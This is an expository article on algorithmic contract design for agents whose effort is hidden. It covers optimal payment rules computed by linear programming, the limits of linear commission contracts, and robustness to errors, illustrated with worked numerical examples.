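# Algorithmic contract design: computing and learning payment rules for agents whose effort is hidden

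## Hidden effort and payment by results

Algorithmic contract design studies how to pay for delegated work when the payer cannot see how the worker does it. A contract is a rule, known to both sides before the work starts, that sets a payment for each result the payer may observe. Economists have studied such rules since about 1970 under the name of contract theory. Computer scientists took them up in the 2000s and asked other questions: how long a computer needs to find the best rule, how far a simple rule such as a commission falls short of the best one, and what to do when nobody knows beforehand what the worker can achieve.

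The survey *Algorithmic Contract Theory* by Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024) opens with a website owner who hires a designer through an online freelancing platform. The simplest deal is a fixed fee on completion. The designer then receives the same money for three weeks of careful work as for an old template in new colours, and the owner, who knows little about design, cannot tell which she has bought. Promising a fee for "careful work" would not help, since neither she nor a court could later establish whether the designer had worked carefully. Economists call this conflict moral hazard: the designer must make the effort, but the owner gets the benefit. Platform ratings do little to reduce the problem, because clients tend to inflate them. However, the owner can observe the site's visitor numbers or sales and make the fee depend on them. Several studies cited in the survey found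 that such pay significantly affected the quality of work.

Results are only a rough guide to effort, though, since a good site may open in a bad month. In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) explained that the problem arises when the payer does not see the action and the action influences the outcome without fully determining it. If chance played no part, the payer could infer the action from the outcome. One of Arrow's examples was the physician, whose diligence the patient cannot check. He noted that this example fits the theory poorly, because physicians' fees in practice do not depend on how the patient fares. He thought professional ethics and reputation provide much of the incentive that the theory assigns to money.

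### Actions, outcomes and payments

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, set out the version of the model that most algorithmic work uses. The principal delegates work to an agent, receives the rewards and pays the agent. The agent does the work and chooses one of n actions. Action i has a cost cᵢ ≥ 0 to the agent, which may stand for hours, money or trouble. It leads to outcome j, one of m possible outcomes, with probability qᵢⱼ, and outcome j brings the principal a reward rⱼ ≥ 0. The expected reward of action i is therefore Rᵢ = qᵢ₁r₁ + … + qᵢₘrₘ. Both parties know all these numbers, and the only thing the principal doesn't know is which action the agent chose.

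A contract is a list of payments (t₁, …, tₘ), one for each outcome, and the expected payment for action i is Tᵢ = qᵢ₁t₁ + … + qᵢₘtₘ. The model takes both parties to be risk-neutral. They care only about averages, so an even chance of 0 or 2 is as good to them as a certain 1. Under action i their expected utilities are

- for the agent, Tᵢ − cᵢ;
- for the principal, Rᵢ − Tᵢ.

Adding the two payoffs cancels the payment and leaves Rᵢ − cᵢ, the welfare of the action. The contract therefore determines how welfare is divided and, through the agent's choice of action, how much there is to divide.

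The principal moves first and commits to the contract. The agent then chooses its best response, the action that maximizes Tᵢ − cᵢ. Payments may not be negative, a requirement called limited liability. As Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues (2012) put it in *Combinatorial agency*, the principal can pay agents but not fine them. One of the actions, usually idleness, has zero cost. These two assumptions also settle participation, or whether the agent accepts the contract, because an agent who can stay idle and never owes anything cannot lose by signing.

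If several actions are equally good for the agent, the usual convention is that the agent takes the one the principal prefers. This favors the principal but makes little difference, since a very small extra payment would normally make the agent strictly prefer that action.

### An example with three actions

The 2026 introduction illustrates this with three actions and three outcomes. In the website example, action 1 is to do nothing, action 2 is to do a passable job and action 3 is to do a careful one. The finished site is worth 0, 1 or 7 to its owner.

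| | Probability of outcome worth 0 | Probability of outcome worth 1 | Probability of outcome worth 7 | Cost to agent | Expected reward | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

A fixed fee fails here. If the principal pays 2 whatever happens, the agent nets 2 by doing nothing, 1 by doing a passable job and 0 by doing a careful one, so he does nothing and she loses 2.

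The contract (0, 1, 3) pays nothing for the worst outcome, 1 for the middle one and 3 for the best. Expected pay is 0 for action 1, 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 3 = 2 for action 2, and 1/6 · 1 + 5/6 · 3 = 8/3 for action 3. After costs, the agent keeps 0, 1 or 2/3, so he chooses action 2 and the principal earns 4 − 2 = 2. She would earn 10/3 from action 3, but switching from action 2 (the passable job) to action 3 (the careful one) would raise the agent's expected pay by only 2/3 and his cost by 1. Part of the problem is the payment for the middle outcome, which mostly rewards action 2 because that outcome is three times as likely after action 2 as after action 3.

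If the principal could see the action, she would ask for the careful job, pay its cost of 2 and keep the entire welfare of 4. Economists call this benchmark the first-best. When she can pay only for results, the best contract in this example earns her 3.5.

The contract (0, 0, 2) illustrates the tie-breaking convention. The agent's expected payoff is 0 from idleness, 1 − 1 = 0 from the passable job (action 2), and −1/3 from the careful job. By convention he takes action 2, and the principal earns 4 − 1 = 3. If she offered 2.02 for the best outcome instead, he would strictly prefer action 2, at an extra expected cost to her of 0.01.

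### Why the agent may not pay the principal

Dütting and Talgam-Cohen's tutorial, *Contract Theory* (2019), treats limited liability as one of the two defining features of the setting, along with hidden action. Without limited liability, the principal could solve the problem by selling the project to the agent, who would keep the whole reward in return for a price of 4, the highest welfare that any action offers. As a contract, this is (−4, −3, 3). Because the agent keeps the whole reward, he chooses the careful job and expects 6 − 4 − 2 = 0, while the principal receives 4 for certain. But one time in six, the agent has to pay the principal 3 on top of his effort cost of 2. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) finds this solution unsatisfying because salespeople do not usually buy the firm they sell for. Sappington's *Limited Liability Contracts*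 (1983) had examined what a principal should do when a risk-neutral agent's penalties are capped, and *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020) credits the present form of the model to him.

The older economic literature lets payments go both ways but rules out the sale by assuming that the agent dislikes risk. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) gives the example of a machine repairman whose effort sets the average time until the machine breaks down. In its numerical solution, an owner who can see the effort pays a flat 1/4 and the repairman works at level 1. When she cannot see it, his pay has to rise with the time the machine runs, so he carries a risk that she could have borne more easily, and his effort drops to 1/2. The waste in that model comes from putting risk on the wrong person, whereas under limited liability it arises because the principal must leave some money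 with the agent and may settle for a lesser action to reduce that amount.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), lists three cases in which hidden effort does no harm. In the first, chance plays no part in the outcome. In the second, the agent is risk-neutral and can rent the whole enterprise. In the third, slack work can produce results that proper work never could, so the principal can recognize it with certainty and punish it severely. Renting and severe punishment both require an agent with something to lose, which limited liability rules out.

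### Hidden action and hidden information

Arrow distinguished hidden action from hidden information. With hidden information, the agent knows something the principal does not, and the principal cannot check whether he uses that knowledge in her interest. For example, bidders for an oil lease may have drilled test wells, and the government selling the lease does not know what they found. Insurance has both problems. Fire insurance makes owners less careful, which is a hidden action. Life insurance attracts people who have reason to expect an early death, and the insurer does not know those reasons.

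Auctions, and mechanism design more generally, deal with hidden information, and their designers look for rules under which participants do best by reporting truthfully what they know. In the basic contract problem, the agent has nothing to report because the principal already knows every number in the table, and the payments have to make effort worthwhile for the agent. The 2024 survey, following the economist Bernard Salanié, also distinguishes problems by who moves first. In auctions and contracts, the uninformed party moves first by setting the terms. If the informed party moves first, as when an attorney who knows whether the client is guilty decides how to argue before the judge, the subject is information design. Real cases often mix these categories. A freelancer's skill and diligence may both be hidden, and a principal who faces many such agents has to deal with their private types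 and hidden actions together.

### From economics to algorithms

According to Holmström, Robert Wilson in 1969 and Stephen Ross in 1973 asked when a principal and an agent who share risk optimally would also rank risky prospects the same way. James Mirrlees was the first to study in general how to motivate the agent. He also contributed the approach used in the table above, which treats an action as the choice of a probability distribution over outcomes and leaves the sources of luck unmodelled. Holmström built on this approach in a 1979 article to study what a contract should depend on. He concluded that any further signal is worth using, however noisy, if it adds information about the action beyond what the outcome reveals.

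Most analyses at the time represented the agent's choice by a condition from calculus, that the agent's utility be level at the chosen action. Mirrlees had shown that this shortcut is generally invalid, because a level point need not be the agent's best choice. In *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, Grossman and Hart (1983) instead took the actions one at a time and found the best way to induce each by convex programming, a well-understood type of optimization. This made contract design a problem that a computer can solve.

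A Soviet literature developed in parallel. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, dates it from 1969, when V. N. Burkov began to model organizations whose members pursue their own goals. Yu. B. Germeier's 1971 work studied games in which one player announces a response to the other's choice. These games have the same general structure as a contract. Researchers in the two literatures did not cite each other in the early years.

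Computer scientists came to incentives through mechanism design, motivated by the internet, where machines serve their owners' interests. *Combinatorial agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2006) addressed the complementary problem of hidden actions, for teams whose efforts combine in complicated ways. Few researchers followed at first, and in 2018 Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen knew of only three lines of clearly computational work on contracts. Their own paper, presented at a conference in 2019, studies by what factor a simple contract can fall short of the best one. The literature has grown quickly since. The 2024 survey attributes the interest to the move of freelance work, health care payment and similar business into large, data-rich online settings. The 2026 introduction adds AI agents, whose providers mostly charge by the amount of text processed or by subscription, regardless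 of results.

### Four terms from computer science

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For the basic contract problem, the input is the table, so its size depends on the number of actions, the number of outcomes and the number of digits in each entry. Doubling the number of actions might multiply the running time by four or eight. By contrast, if an algorithm tries every possible team from a pool of workers, each additional worker doubles the number of teams it must check. A pool of 50 workers allows more than 10¹⁵ teams.

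A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP). If they are right, no algorithm for an NP-hard problem is both exact and fast on every input, although one may be fast on most inputs or come close to the best answer on all of them.

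The *approximation factor* measures how close an algorithm or a simple contract comes to the best achievable value. It is the largest ratio, over all examples in a given class, of the best achievable value to the value achieved. In the three-action example, the contract (0, 1, 3) earns the principal 2 where 3.5 is possible, a ratio of 1.75. A factor of 1 means that the optimum is always achieved, and a factor of 2 guarantees at least half of it.

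When someone has to learn while making repeated decisions, their *regret* is the total payoff they lose compared with the best single fixed choice in hindsight. Suppose a principal who does not know the table offers (0, 1, 3) for 40 rounds, then finds the best contract and keeps it for another 60. Her expected regret is 40 · 1.5 = 60. If she had never changed contracts, it would have kept growing by 1.5 per round. A learning method counts as successful if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because the average loss per round then tends to zero.

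## The best contract and how to compute it

In the example with three actions, the best contract is (0, 0, 3), which pays 3 for the best outcome and nothing otherwise. It leaves the principal 3.5. To find it, she first works out the smallest expected payment that would make the agent choose each action. She then picks the action that leaves her the most after that payment.

### The cheapest contract for one action

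Suppose the principal wants the agent to take action i. The cheapest contract for this purpose solves the following problem:

- minimize the expected payment Tᵢ = qᵢ₁t₁ + … + qᵢₘtₘ
- subject to Tᵢ − cᵢ ≥ Tₖ − cₖ for every other action k
- and tⱼ ≥ 0 for every outcome j.

The middle line contains the n − 1 incentive constraints, one per alternative action, which ensure that the agent would not gain by switching to any of them. The last line is limited liability. The program needs no separate constraint to ensure that the agent accepts the contract, because he has a free action and so cannot lose by signing.

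The payments are the only unknowns, and the objective and constraints are linear in them, so the problem is a linear program, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. The principal's rewards do not appear in it because choosing an action fixes her expected reward. The outcomes then matter only as evidence of what the agent did.

Take the careful job, action 3. Paying for the worst outcome would only make idleness more attractive, so t₁ = 0. Two incentive constraints remain:

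- against idleness, t₂/6 + 5t₃/6 − 2 ≥ 0;
- against the passable job, t₂/6 + 5t₃/6 − 2 ≥ t₂/2 + t₃/2 − 1, which simplifies to t₃ ≥ t₂ + 3.

The cheapest solution is t₂ = 0 and t₃ = 3, at an expected payment of 5/6 · 3 = 2.5. Solving the program for each action gives this comparison:

| Action induced | A cheapest contract | Expected payment | Principal's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
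| 1 (idleness) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (passable job) | (0, 2, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (careful job) | (0, 0, 3) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The principal therefore induces the careful job and earns 3.5, whereas paying the agent a fixed share of the reward would earn her at most 3. She has to leave the agent 0.5 after costs because he could get that much under the same contract by doing a passable job.

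### Why one program per action is enough

In their 2024 survey, Dütting and colleagues credit this method to Grossman and Hart. Any contract leads the agent to choose some action, and the program for that action gives the smallest payment that induces it. No contract can therefore earn the principal more than the best row of the table. The table always has at least one row, because paying nothing induces an action that costs the agent nothing.

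At (0, 0, 3) the agent is indifferent between the careful and the passable job, and the calculation assumes that he picks the careful one. This agrees with the tie-breaking convention, because if the principal preferred another tied action, the same contract would induce that action too, and the program for that action would have produced a better row.

Linear programming also bounds the number of outcomes an optimal contract needs to pay for. Suppose there are n actions and m outcomes. If a program of this kind is feasible, it has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible region, where at least m constraints hold with equality. Only n − 1 of these can be incentive constraints, so at least m − n + 1 of the equalities have the form tⱼ = 0. Some optimal contract therefore pays for at most n − 1 outcomes, so with three actions, two positive payments are enough even if there are a thousand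 possible outcomes.

### Actions that no contract can induce

For some actions the program has no solution. To see which, it helps to look at the program's dual, a companion problem that puts a weight λₖ ≥ 0 on each incentive constraint. Multiply each constraint by its weight and add them up. Writing Σₖ for the sum over all actions other than i, suppose the weights satisfy

Σₖ λₖ(qᵢⱼ − qₖⱼ) ≤ qᵢⱼ for every outcome j.

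Then every contract that induces action i costs at least Σₖ λₖ(cᵢ − cₖ) in expectation. The dual problem is to find the weights that maximize this lower bound. For the careful job, a weight of 5/2 on the passable job and 0 on idleness gives a bound of 5/2 · (2 − 1) = 2.5, which confirms that no contract can induce the careful job for less.

The dual also shows that some contract can induce action i if and only if no mixture of the other actions produces the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost. The survey attributes this condition to Hermalin and Katz (1991).

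One direction can be proved without the dual. If such a mixture exists, then under any contract, an agent who draws his action at random from it has the same expected pay as under action i but a lower average cost. At least one action in the mixture must therefore be better for him than i.

For the other direction, we assume that no contract induces action i, so the original program has no solution. The size of the payment doesn't matter here, so we replace the program's objective with zero. The condition on the weights becomes Σₖ λₖ(qᵢⱼ − qₖⱼ) ≤ 0. Setting all weights to zero satisfies it, so the dual has a solution. By the duality theorem, the dual's objective, Σₖ λₖ(cᵢ − cₖ), can then grow without limit, so some weights make it positive. Dividing these weights by their sum gives a mixture of actions. Its average cost is below cᵢ, and it gives every outcome at least the probability that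 action i gives it. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so they must be equal, and this is the cheaper mixture that the condition describes.

Suppose the web designer has a fourth method that produces the outcome worth 1 with probability 1/3 and the outcome worth 7 with probability 2/3. Tossing a coin between the passable and the careful job gives the same probabilities at an average cost of 1.5. So if the fourth method costs 1.6, no contract can induce it, even though its welfare of 3.4 is higher than that of the passable job.

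### Paying for the strongest evidence

Why (0, 0, 3) pays for a single outcome is easiest to see when the agent has only two choices, working at cost c or shirking for free. One positive payment is then enough. Suppose the principal pays t for an outcome that has probability w if the agent works and s if he shirks. He works if wt − c ≥ st, so the smallest sufficient payment is t = c/(w − s). Its expected cost to the principal is wt = c/(1 − s/w). Dütting and Talgam-Cohen conclude that she should pay for the outcome with the largest likelihood ratio w/s, which is the outcome whose probability increases by the largest factor when the agent works.

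The payment needed to induce work rises steeply as success becomes weaker evidence that the agent worked. If work costs the agent 1 and succeeds with probability 0.8, while shirking succeeds with probability 0.3, the principal must pay 2 for success, or 1.6 on average. If shirking instead succeeds with probability 0.7, she must pay 10, or 8 on average.

The same rule covers the three-action example, because idleness leads to an outcome that neither of the other actions produces. The ratio of an outcome's probability under the careful job to its probability under the passable job is (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3 for the middle outcome and (5/6)/(1/2) = 5/3 for the best outcome. If a contract pays 1 for the middle outcome, replacing that payment with an extra 0.2 for the best outcome leaves expected pay for the careful job unchanged, since 1/6 = 5/6 · 0.2. Expected pay for the passable job falls by 1/2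 − 1/10 = 0.4. Moving money to the best outcome makes the passable job less tempting without raising the principal's expected payment for the careful job. The reasoning resembles a statistical test of whether the agent did the work.

Optimal contracts are also simple when there are only two outcomes, a failure worth nothing and a success, however many actions the agent has. The principal can replace any payment for failure with a higher payment for success that leaves the agent's expected pay for his current action unchanged. Actions less likely to succeed then pay him less than before, so he either keeps his current action or switches to one that succeeds more often. Neither response hurts the principal if she pays less for success than it is worth to her. The best contract therefore pays only for success, which gives the agent a fixed share of the reward.

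### Pay that falls as results improve

With more outcomes, the best result is not always the strongest evidence of effort. In the survey's example, a salesperson sells nothing without effort. Moderate effort costs 1 and sells 3 units with probability 1/3 and 12 with probability 2/3. Full effort costs 2 and sells 9 units with probability 1/3 and 12 with probability 2/3. Each unit is worth 1 to the principal. The optimal contract pays 6 for selling 9 units and nothing for selling 12. Since 12 sales are equally likely under moderate and full effort, paying for them gives the salesperson no reason to choose full effort over moderate. Under this contract, the principal on average earns 11 from sales, pays 2 and keeps 9. If pay must never fall as sales rise, she can keep at most 8.

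That advantage of 1 depends on the salesperson reporting honestly. In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues warn that pay that falls as sales rise gives a salesperson a reason to hide or cancel orders. Here, a salesperson who has sold 12 units could cancel three orders and collect 6. Full effort would remain his best choice, but the principal would receive 9 and pay 6 every time, leaving her 3.

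Another example from that paper has four levels of effort and six outcomes, worth 1, 1.1, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The optimal contract pays about 0.15 for the outcome worth 4.9, 3.93 for the one worth 5, 2.04 for the one worth 5.1, and nothing for the rest. These figures would be hard to justify to the person receiving them, and one of Dütting and Talgam-Cohen's criticisms of the method is that its contracts "may seem arbitrary". The lack of payment for 5.2 can be explained, though, because only the highest effort can produce that outcome and the principal does not want the highest effort, which adds 0.1 to her expected reward but 0.2 to the agent's cost.

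In this second example, a better result is always stronger evidence of higher effort, a property known as the monotone likelihood ratio. If the agent chooses only between working and shirking, this property ensures that pay never falls as results improve, but it isn't enough when there are more actions. According to Dütting and Talgam-Cohen, it is enough if costlier actions also have higher welfare, but they consider this assumption too strong to rely on.

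Both examples arise because outcomes determine the principal's reward and are also her only evidence of the agent's action. Optimal payments are based on this evidence, so they will seem strange to someone who expects pay to depend on how much the outcome is worth.

### Small errors and large losses

The method also assumes that the principal knows every probability and cost exactly. Wang, Dütting and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Contract Design via Discontinuous Networks*, examine how her payoff depends on the payments. Her payoff changes linearly with the payments as long as the agent's best response stays the same, but it can jump where his best response changes. At such a point, the agent gets the same payoff from two actions. The principal gets the rest of the welfare, so the size of the jump is the difference in welfare between the two actions.

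The best contract always lies on the edge of a region of contracts that lead the agent to take the same action, since anywhere else the principal could pay slightly less for that action. An exactly optimal contract therefore tends to be right next to a jump in the principal's payoff, and these jumps also make the payoff hard to learn from examples. Common neural networks represent continuous functions and are least accurate near the edges, so Wang and colleagues built a network whose output can jump there.

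In the three-action example, suppose the careful job really costs the agent 2.01 instead of 2. Under (0, 0, 3), he now gets 2.5 − 2.01 = 0.49 from the careful job and still gets 0.5 from the passable job, so he switches. The principal then earns 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 instead of the 3.5 she expected. An error of half a percent in one cost reduces her profit by more than a quarter. Had she known the true cost, she could have offered (0, 0, 3.03) and earned 3.475, so nearly all of the loss comes from using a contract fitted to the wrong cost.

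The principal can protect herself against an agent who may not take exactly his best action by paying a little more than the minimum. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent who may take any action whose payoff to him is less than δ below the best. The principal assumes he will take whichever of these is worst for her. If rewards and costs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, she can guarantee herself at least OPT − 2√δ + δ, where OPT is her best payoff from an agent who always takes his best action.

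The proof starts from the ordinary optimal contract and adds to each payment a fraction *a* of what the principal would have kept. The agent now has a stake in her payoff, so if he chooses an action that would have earned her less than OPT under the old contract, he loses at least *a* times the shortfall. If he gives up less than δ, the shortfall must be below δ/*a*. The principal keeps a fraction 1 − *a* of the old payoff, so she gets at least (1 − *a*)(OPT − δ/*a*), and choosing *a* = √δ gives the guarantee.

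This is a worst-case figure, and protection can cost the principal much less. If the agent in the three-action example may give up any amount less than 0.07, the guarantee is only about 2.2 in the original units. The contract (0, 0, 3.21) makes the careful job better for him than the passable one by exactly 0.07, and it earns the principal 3.325.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues also show how to compute the best protected contract in polynomial time. Their algorithm solves n + 1 linear programs for every pair of a best response and a worst near-best response, then keeps the best result. In general games where one player commits first, the corresponding problem is NP-hard even to approximate.

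## Paying a fixed share of the reward

A linear contract gives the agent a fixed share α of the principal's reward, so outcome j pays tⱼ = αrⱼ. Sales commissions, sharecropping and lawyers' contingency fees work this way. Better results always bring higher pay, so a salesperson on commission has no reason to cancel orders. A commission also rewards the next sale equally at any time of year. Under a bonus for reaching an annual target, the agent stops working once he has reached it, or when the year is nearly over and the target is still far off, as Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues (2016) point out in *Bounds on the welfare loss from moral hazard with limited liability*.

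If the agent receives a share α of the reward and takes an action with expected reward R and cost c, the agent expects αR − c and the principal expects (1 − α)R. The outcome probabilities affect these payoffs only through R, so a principal who knows just the expected rewards and costs can work out the best share. Dütting and colleagues proved that no other contract guarantees her more in the worst case, given only that knowledge.

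### How the agent's choice changes with the share

On a graph of the agent's payoff against the share α, each action is a straight line with slope R. The line rises from −c at α = 0 to the action's welfare, R − c, at α = 1. At every share, the agent chooses the action whose line is highest, so his payoff follows the upper edge of all the lines, called the upper envelope.

In the website example, the lines are 0 for idleness, 4α − 1 for the passable job and 6α − 2 for the careful job. The line for idleness is highest up to α = 1/4, the one for the passable job from 1/4 to 1/2, and the one for the careful job from 1/2 onwards.

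The shares at which the envelope passes from one line to another are the critical values. To find them, compare an action (R, c) with a more productive and more costly one (R′, c′). The agent weakly prefers the costlier action if αR′ − c′ ≥ αR − c, which rearranges to

α ≥ (c′ − c)/(R′ − R).

The threshold between two jobs is the extra cost divided by the extra reward. Between idleness and the passable job it is (1 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 1/4, and between the passable and the careful job it is (2 − 1)/(6 − 4) = 1/2. The lines for idleness and the careful job cross at 1/3, but this is not a threshold because the passable job is better than both there.

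Some actions never reach the envelope. Suppose three actions are certain to produce results worth 1, 3 and 6, at costs of 0, 1 and 2. No share makes the agent choose the middle action, but a contract that pays 1 for the result worth 3 and nothing otherwise does.

As the share α rises, the agent moves to actions with higher expected rewards, higher costs and higher welfare. The agent's expected payoff from each action is a line in α, whose slope is the action's expected reward and whose height at α = 0 is minus its cost. Rewards rise because a line can only overtake another if it is steeper. Costs rise because the steeper line must have started lower to have been behind. Welfare rises because the steeper line then stays above the other up to α = 1, where each line's height is the action's welfare. At α = 1 the agent keeps the whole reward and chooses the action with the highest welfare, but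 the principal gets nothing.

### Why the best share is a critical value

Between two critical values the agent's action stays the same, so raising the share only costs the principal money. Her payoff (1 − α)R falls steadily until the next critical value, where the agent switches actions and the payoff jumps up. She should therefore pay the lowest share that induces the action she wants, which is either 0 or a critical value.

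In the website example, the principal earns nothing when α is below 1/4. At α = 1/4 she keeps 3/4 · 4 = 3. Her payoff then falls towards 2 as α approaches 1/2, jumps back to 1/2 · 6 = 3 at α = 1/2, and falls to 0 at α = 1. She earns 3 at both critical values, while the agent gets 0 at 1/4 and 1 at 1/2.

With n actions, the principal compares at most n shares, so the calculation is quick if the actions are given as a list. If the agent instead chooses a combination of tasks, the number of critical values becomes a central question, as the survey *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) explains.

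The best contract of any kind, (0, 0, 3), earns the principal 3.5. It induces the careful job with an expected payment of 2.5, whereas a share of 1/2 pays 0.5 for the middle outcome and 3.5 for the best one, for an expected payment of 3.

Linear contracts also waste money by sharing rewards that the principal would have received anyway. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, the agent produces a result worth 1 if he is idle and 3 if he makes an effort, which costs him 4/3. Paying him 4/3 only for the better result leaves the principal 5/3. A linear contract must give him a share of (4/3)/(3 − 1) = 2/3 to induce effort, which leaves the principal 1, the same as if she paid nothing.

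### How large the loss can be

In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues determined the worst-case ratio of the principal's payoff under the best contract to their payoff under the best linear contract.

- With n actions, the ratio can approach n but never exceed it.
- If the highest expected reward is H times the lowest positive one, the worst case grows in proportion to log H.
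- If the highest cost is C times the lowest positive one, it grows in proportion to log C.
- A small number of outcomes gives no such protection. With only three, the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

Each of the first three limits holds regardless of the other quantities, so the loss can be large only if there are many actions and both rewards and costs are widely spread.

The proof for n actions uses the envelope. Number the actions on it from 1 to N in order of appearance, and let αᵢ be the share at which action i takes over, with α₁ = 0. Write Wᵢ = Rᵢ − cᵢ for welfare. At αᵢ the agent is indifferent between actions i − 1 and i, so cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ = αᵢ(Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁). The gain in welfare from one action to the next is then

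Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁ = (1 − αᵢ)(Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) ≤ (1 − αᵢ)Rᵢ.

The right-hand side is what the principal earns by offering the share αᵢ. Action 1 costs nothing, so its welfare R₁ is also what she earns at α₁ = 0. Adding up these steps gives

W_N ≤ (1 − α₁)R₁ + (1 − α₂)R₂ + … + (1 − α_N)R_N.

None of the N terms exceeds the principal's best payoff from a linear contract, so W_N is at most N times that payoff. The agent chooses action N at α = 1, so that action has the highest welfare. No contract can earn the principal more than W_N, because she must at least cover the agent's cost. Since N ≤ n, the best contract earns her at most n times as much as the best linear contract.

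The argument compares linear contracts with the entire welfare, so the bound holds even against a principal who can see the action. In the website example, the terms are 0, 3 and 3, which add up to 6, more than the highest welfare of 4.

The bound in H comes from grouping actions whose expected rewards are within a factor of two of each other, then applying the same sum only to the most productive action in each group. Each group's term is at most twice what the principal earns at the smallest share for which the agent chooses an action in that group, so with K groups the ratio is at most 2K. If expected rewards run from 1 to just under 1,000, there are at most ten groups and the ratio is at most 20, even with a million actions. Grouping by cost gives a similar bound, with a factor of 4 per group.

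Balmaceda and colleagues had earlier bounded a different loss, the ratio of the highest possible welfare (the two parties' combined payoff) to the welfare that results when the principal maximizes her own profit. Under certain regularity conditions, this ratio is at most the number of effort levels, whether she can use any contract or only linear ones. Restricting her to linear contracts therefore does not increase the worst-case welfare loss.

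### A family of worst cases

The step that bounds the welfare gain drops the term (1 − αᵢ)Rᵢ₋₁, which is negligible only if each action has a much higher expected reward than the one before. Dütting and colleagues therefore built their worst case from actions whose rewards grow quickly. For a small number ε, action i has expected reward Rᵢ = 1/εⁱ⁻¹ and cost cᵢ = Rᵢ − i + ε(i − 1). With three actions and ε = 0.1, the values are:

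| Action | Expected reward | Cost | Welfare | Share at which it takes over | Principal's payoff there | Agent's payoff there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.8 |

The critical values are 8.1/9 = 0.9 and 89.1/90 = 0.99. Each step multiplies the reward by ten and divides the principal's share by ten, so she always earns 1 and all the additional welfare goes to the agent. Their 2026 introduction calls this the equal-revenue setting.

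Suppose each action always leads to its own outcome, worth 1, 10 or 100. The principal can then pay 97.2 for the outcome worth 100 and nothing otherwise. The agent breaks even on action 3 and takes it by the tie-breaking convention, so the principal keeps the whole surplus of 2.8. With ε = 0.01 she would keep 2.98, and her payoff approaches 3 as ε shrinks further, while linear contracts still earn her 1.

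In this version the outcome reveals the agent's action, so nothing is really hidden. A fairly simple contract, in which the principal keeps the first 2.8 of any reward and the agent gets the rest, also solves the problem. The agent again breaks even on action 3, and the principal again earns 2.8.

Dütting and colleagues therefore constructed a harder version with random outcomes. With the numbers above, the outcomes are worth 0, 100 and 101. Action 1 produces 100 with probability 0.01 and action 2 with probability 0.1; otherwise they produce 0. Action 3 produces 100 with probability 0.99 and 101 with probability 0.01. Expected rewards are almost unchanged, and the best linear contract earns about 1.01. But only action 3 can produce 101, so the principal can pay 9,720 for that outcome and nothing for the others. The agent's expected payment for action 3 is then 97.2, which equals his cost,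 and the principal keeps 2.81 on average.

Without the outcome worth 101, the only outcomes would be failure and success. A linear contract would then be optimal, and no contract could earn the principal more than 1. Almost all of the non-linear contract's advantage comes from an outcome that adds 0.01 to the expected reward but proves what the agent did.

Other contracts under which pay never falls as results improve have nearly the same weakness. Dütting and colleagues added one more costly action and obtained cases in which even the best such contract falls short of the optimum by a factor close to n − 1.

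### Whether such cases are realistic

A loss factor close to n requires extreme rewards and costs. With ten actions and ε = 0.1, the optimum is 9.1 times the best linear payoff, but the most productive action yields a billion times as much as the least productive. With ε = 1/2, rewards range only from 1 to 512, and the loss factor falls to 5.5. That range is easier to imagine, but the agent would have to spend 506.5 to produce 512. Dütting and colleagues believe that few if any popular versions of the model combine many actions with such wide spreads of rewards and costs. For private-market investing, *Three Tiers and Thresholds* (2025) proves that the best linear contract earns at least half the optimum.

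The contracts that beat the linear one also seem unrealistic. In the example with random outcomes, the agent spends 97.2 and gets nothing 99 times out of 100. If the probability of the rare outcome were 0.009 instead of 0.01, his expected pay would drop to about 87.5 and he would no longer choose action 3. Balmaceda and colleagues call a bonus paid only for the top outcome "quite implausible" when outcomes vary continuously, because that outcome has probability zero and the bonus would have to be infinite.

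The bad cases also depend on the agent responding exactly to his incentives. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020), by the same three authors as the 2019 bounds, considers an agent who accepts the principal's recommended action if raising his pay for it by a fraction δ would make it his best choice. Some linear contract then earns her a fraction of the highest welfare that depends only on δ, not on the number of actions. In the three-action case above, δ = 0.01 lets her induce action 3 with a share of about 0.979 and keep 2.09 instead of 1. This tolerance is small compared with the agent's pay of 98 but large compared with his profit. He nets 0.71 from action 3 and would net 1.69 from action 2, so an agent who watches his profit closely would choose action 2.

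A fixed share also loses substantial profit in more ordinary models. *On the Design and Performance of Piece-Rate Contracts* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2009) studies a risk-averse agent who chooses his effort on a continuous scale, so the bound n doesn't apply. In the paper's main example, the best share is 25%, and it earns the principal 56% of the optimal profit. The profit ranges from 92% of the optimum when effort has little effect on output to 41% when it has a very large effect. A fixed share pays too much for the lowest outputs and too little for the highest.

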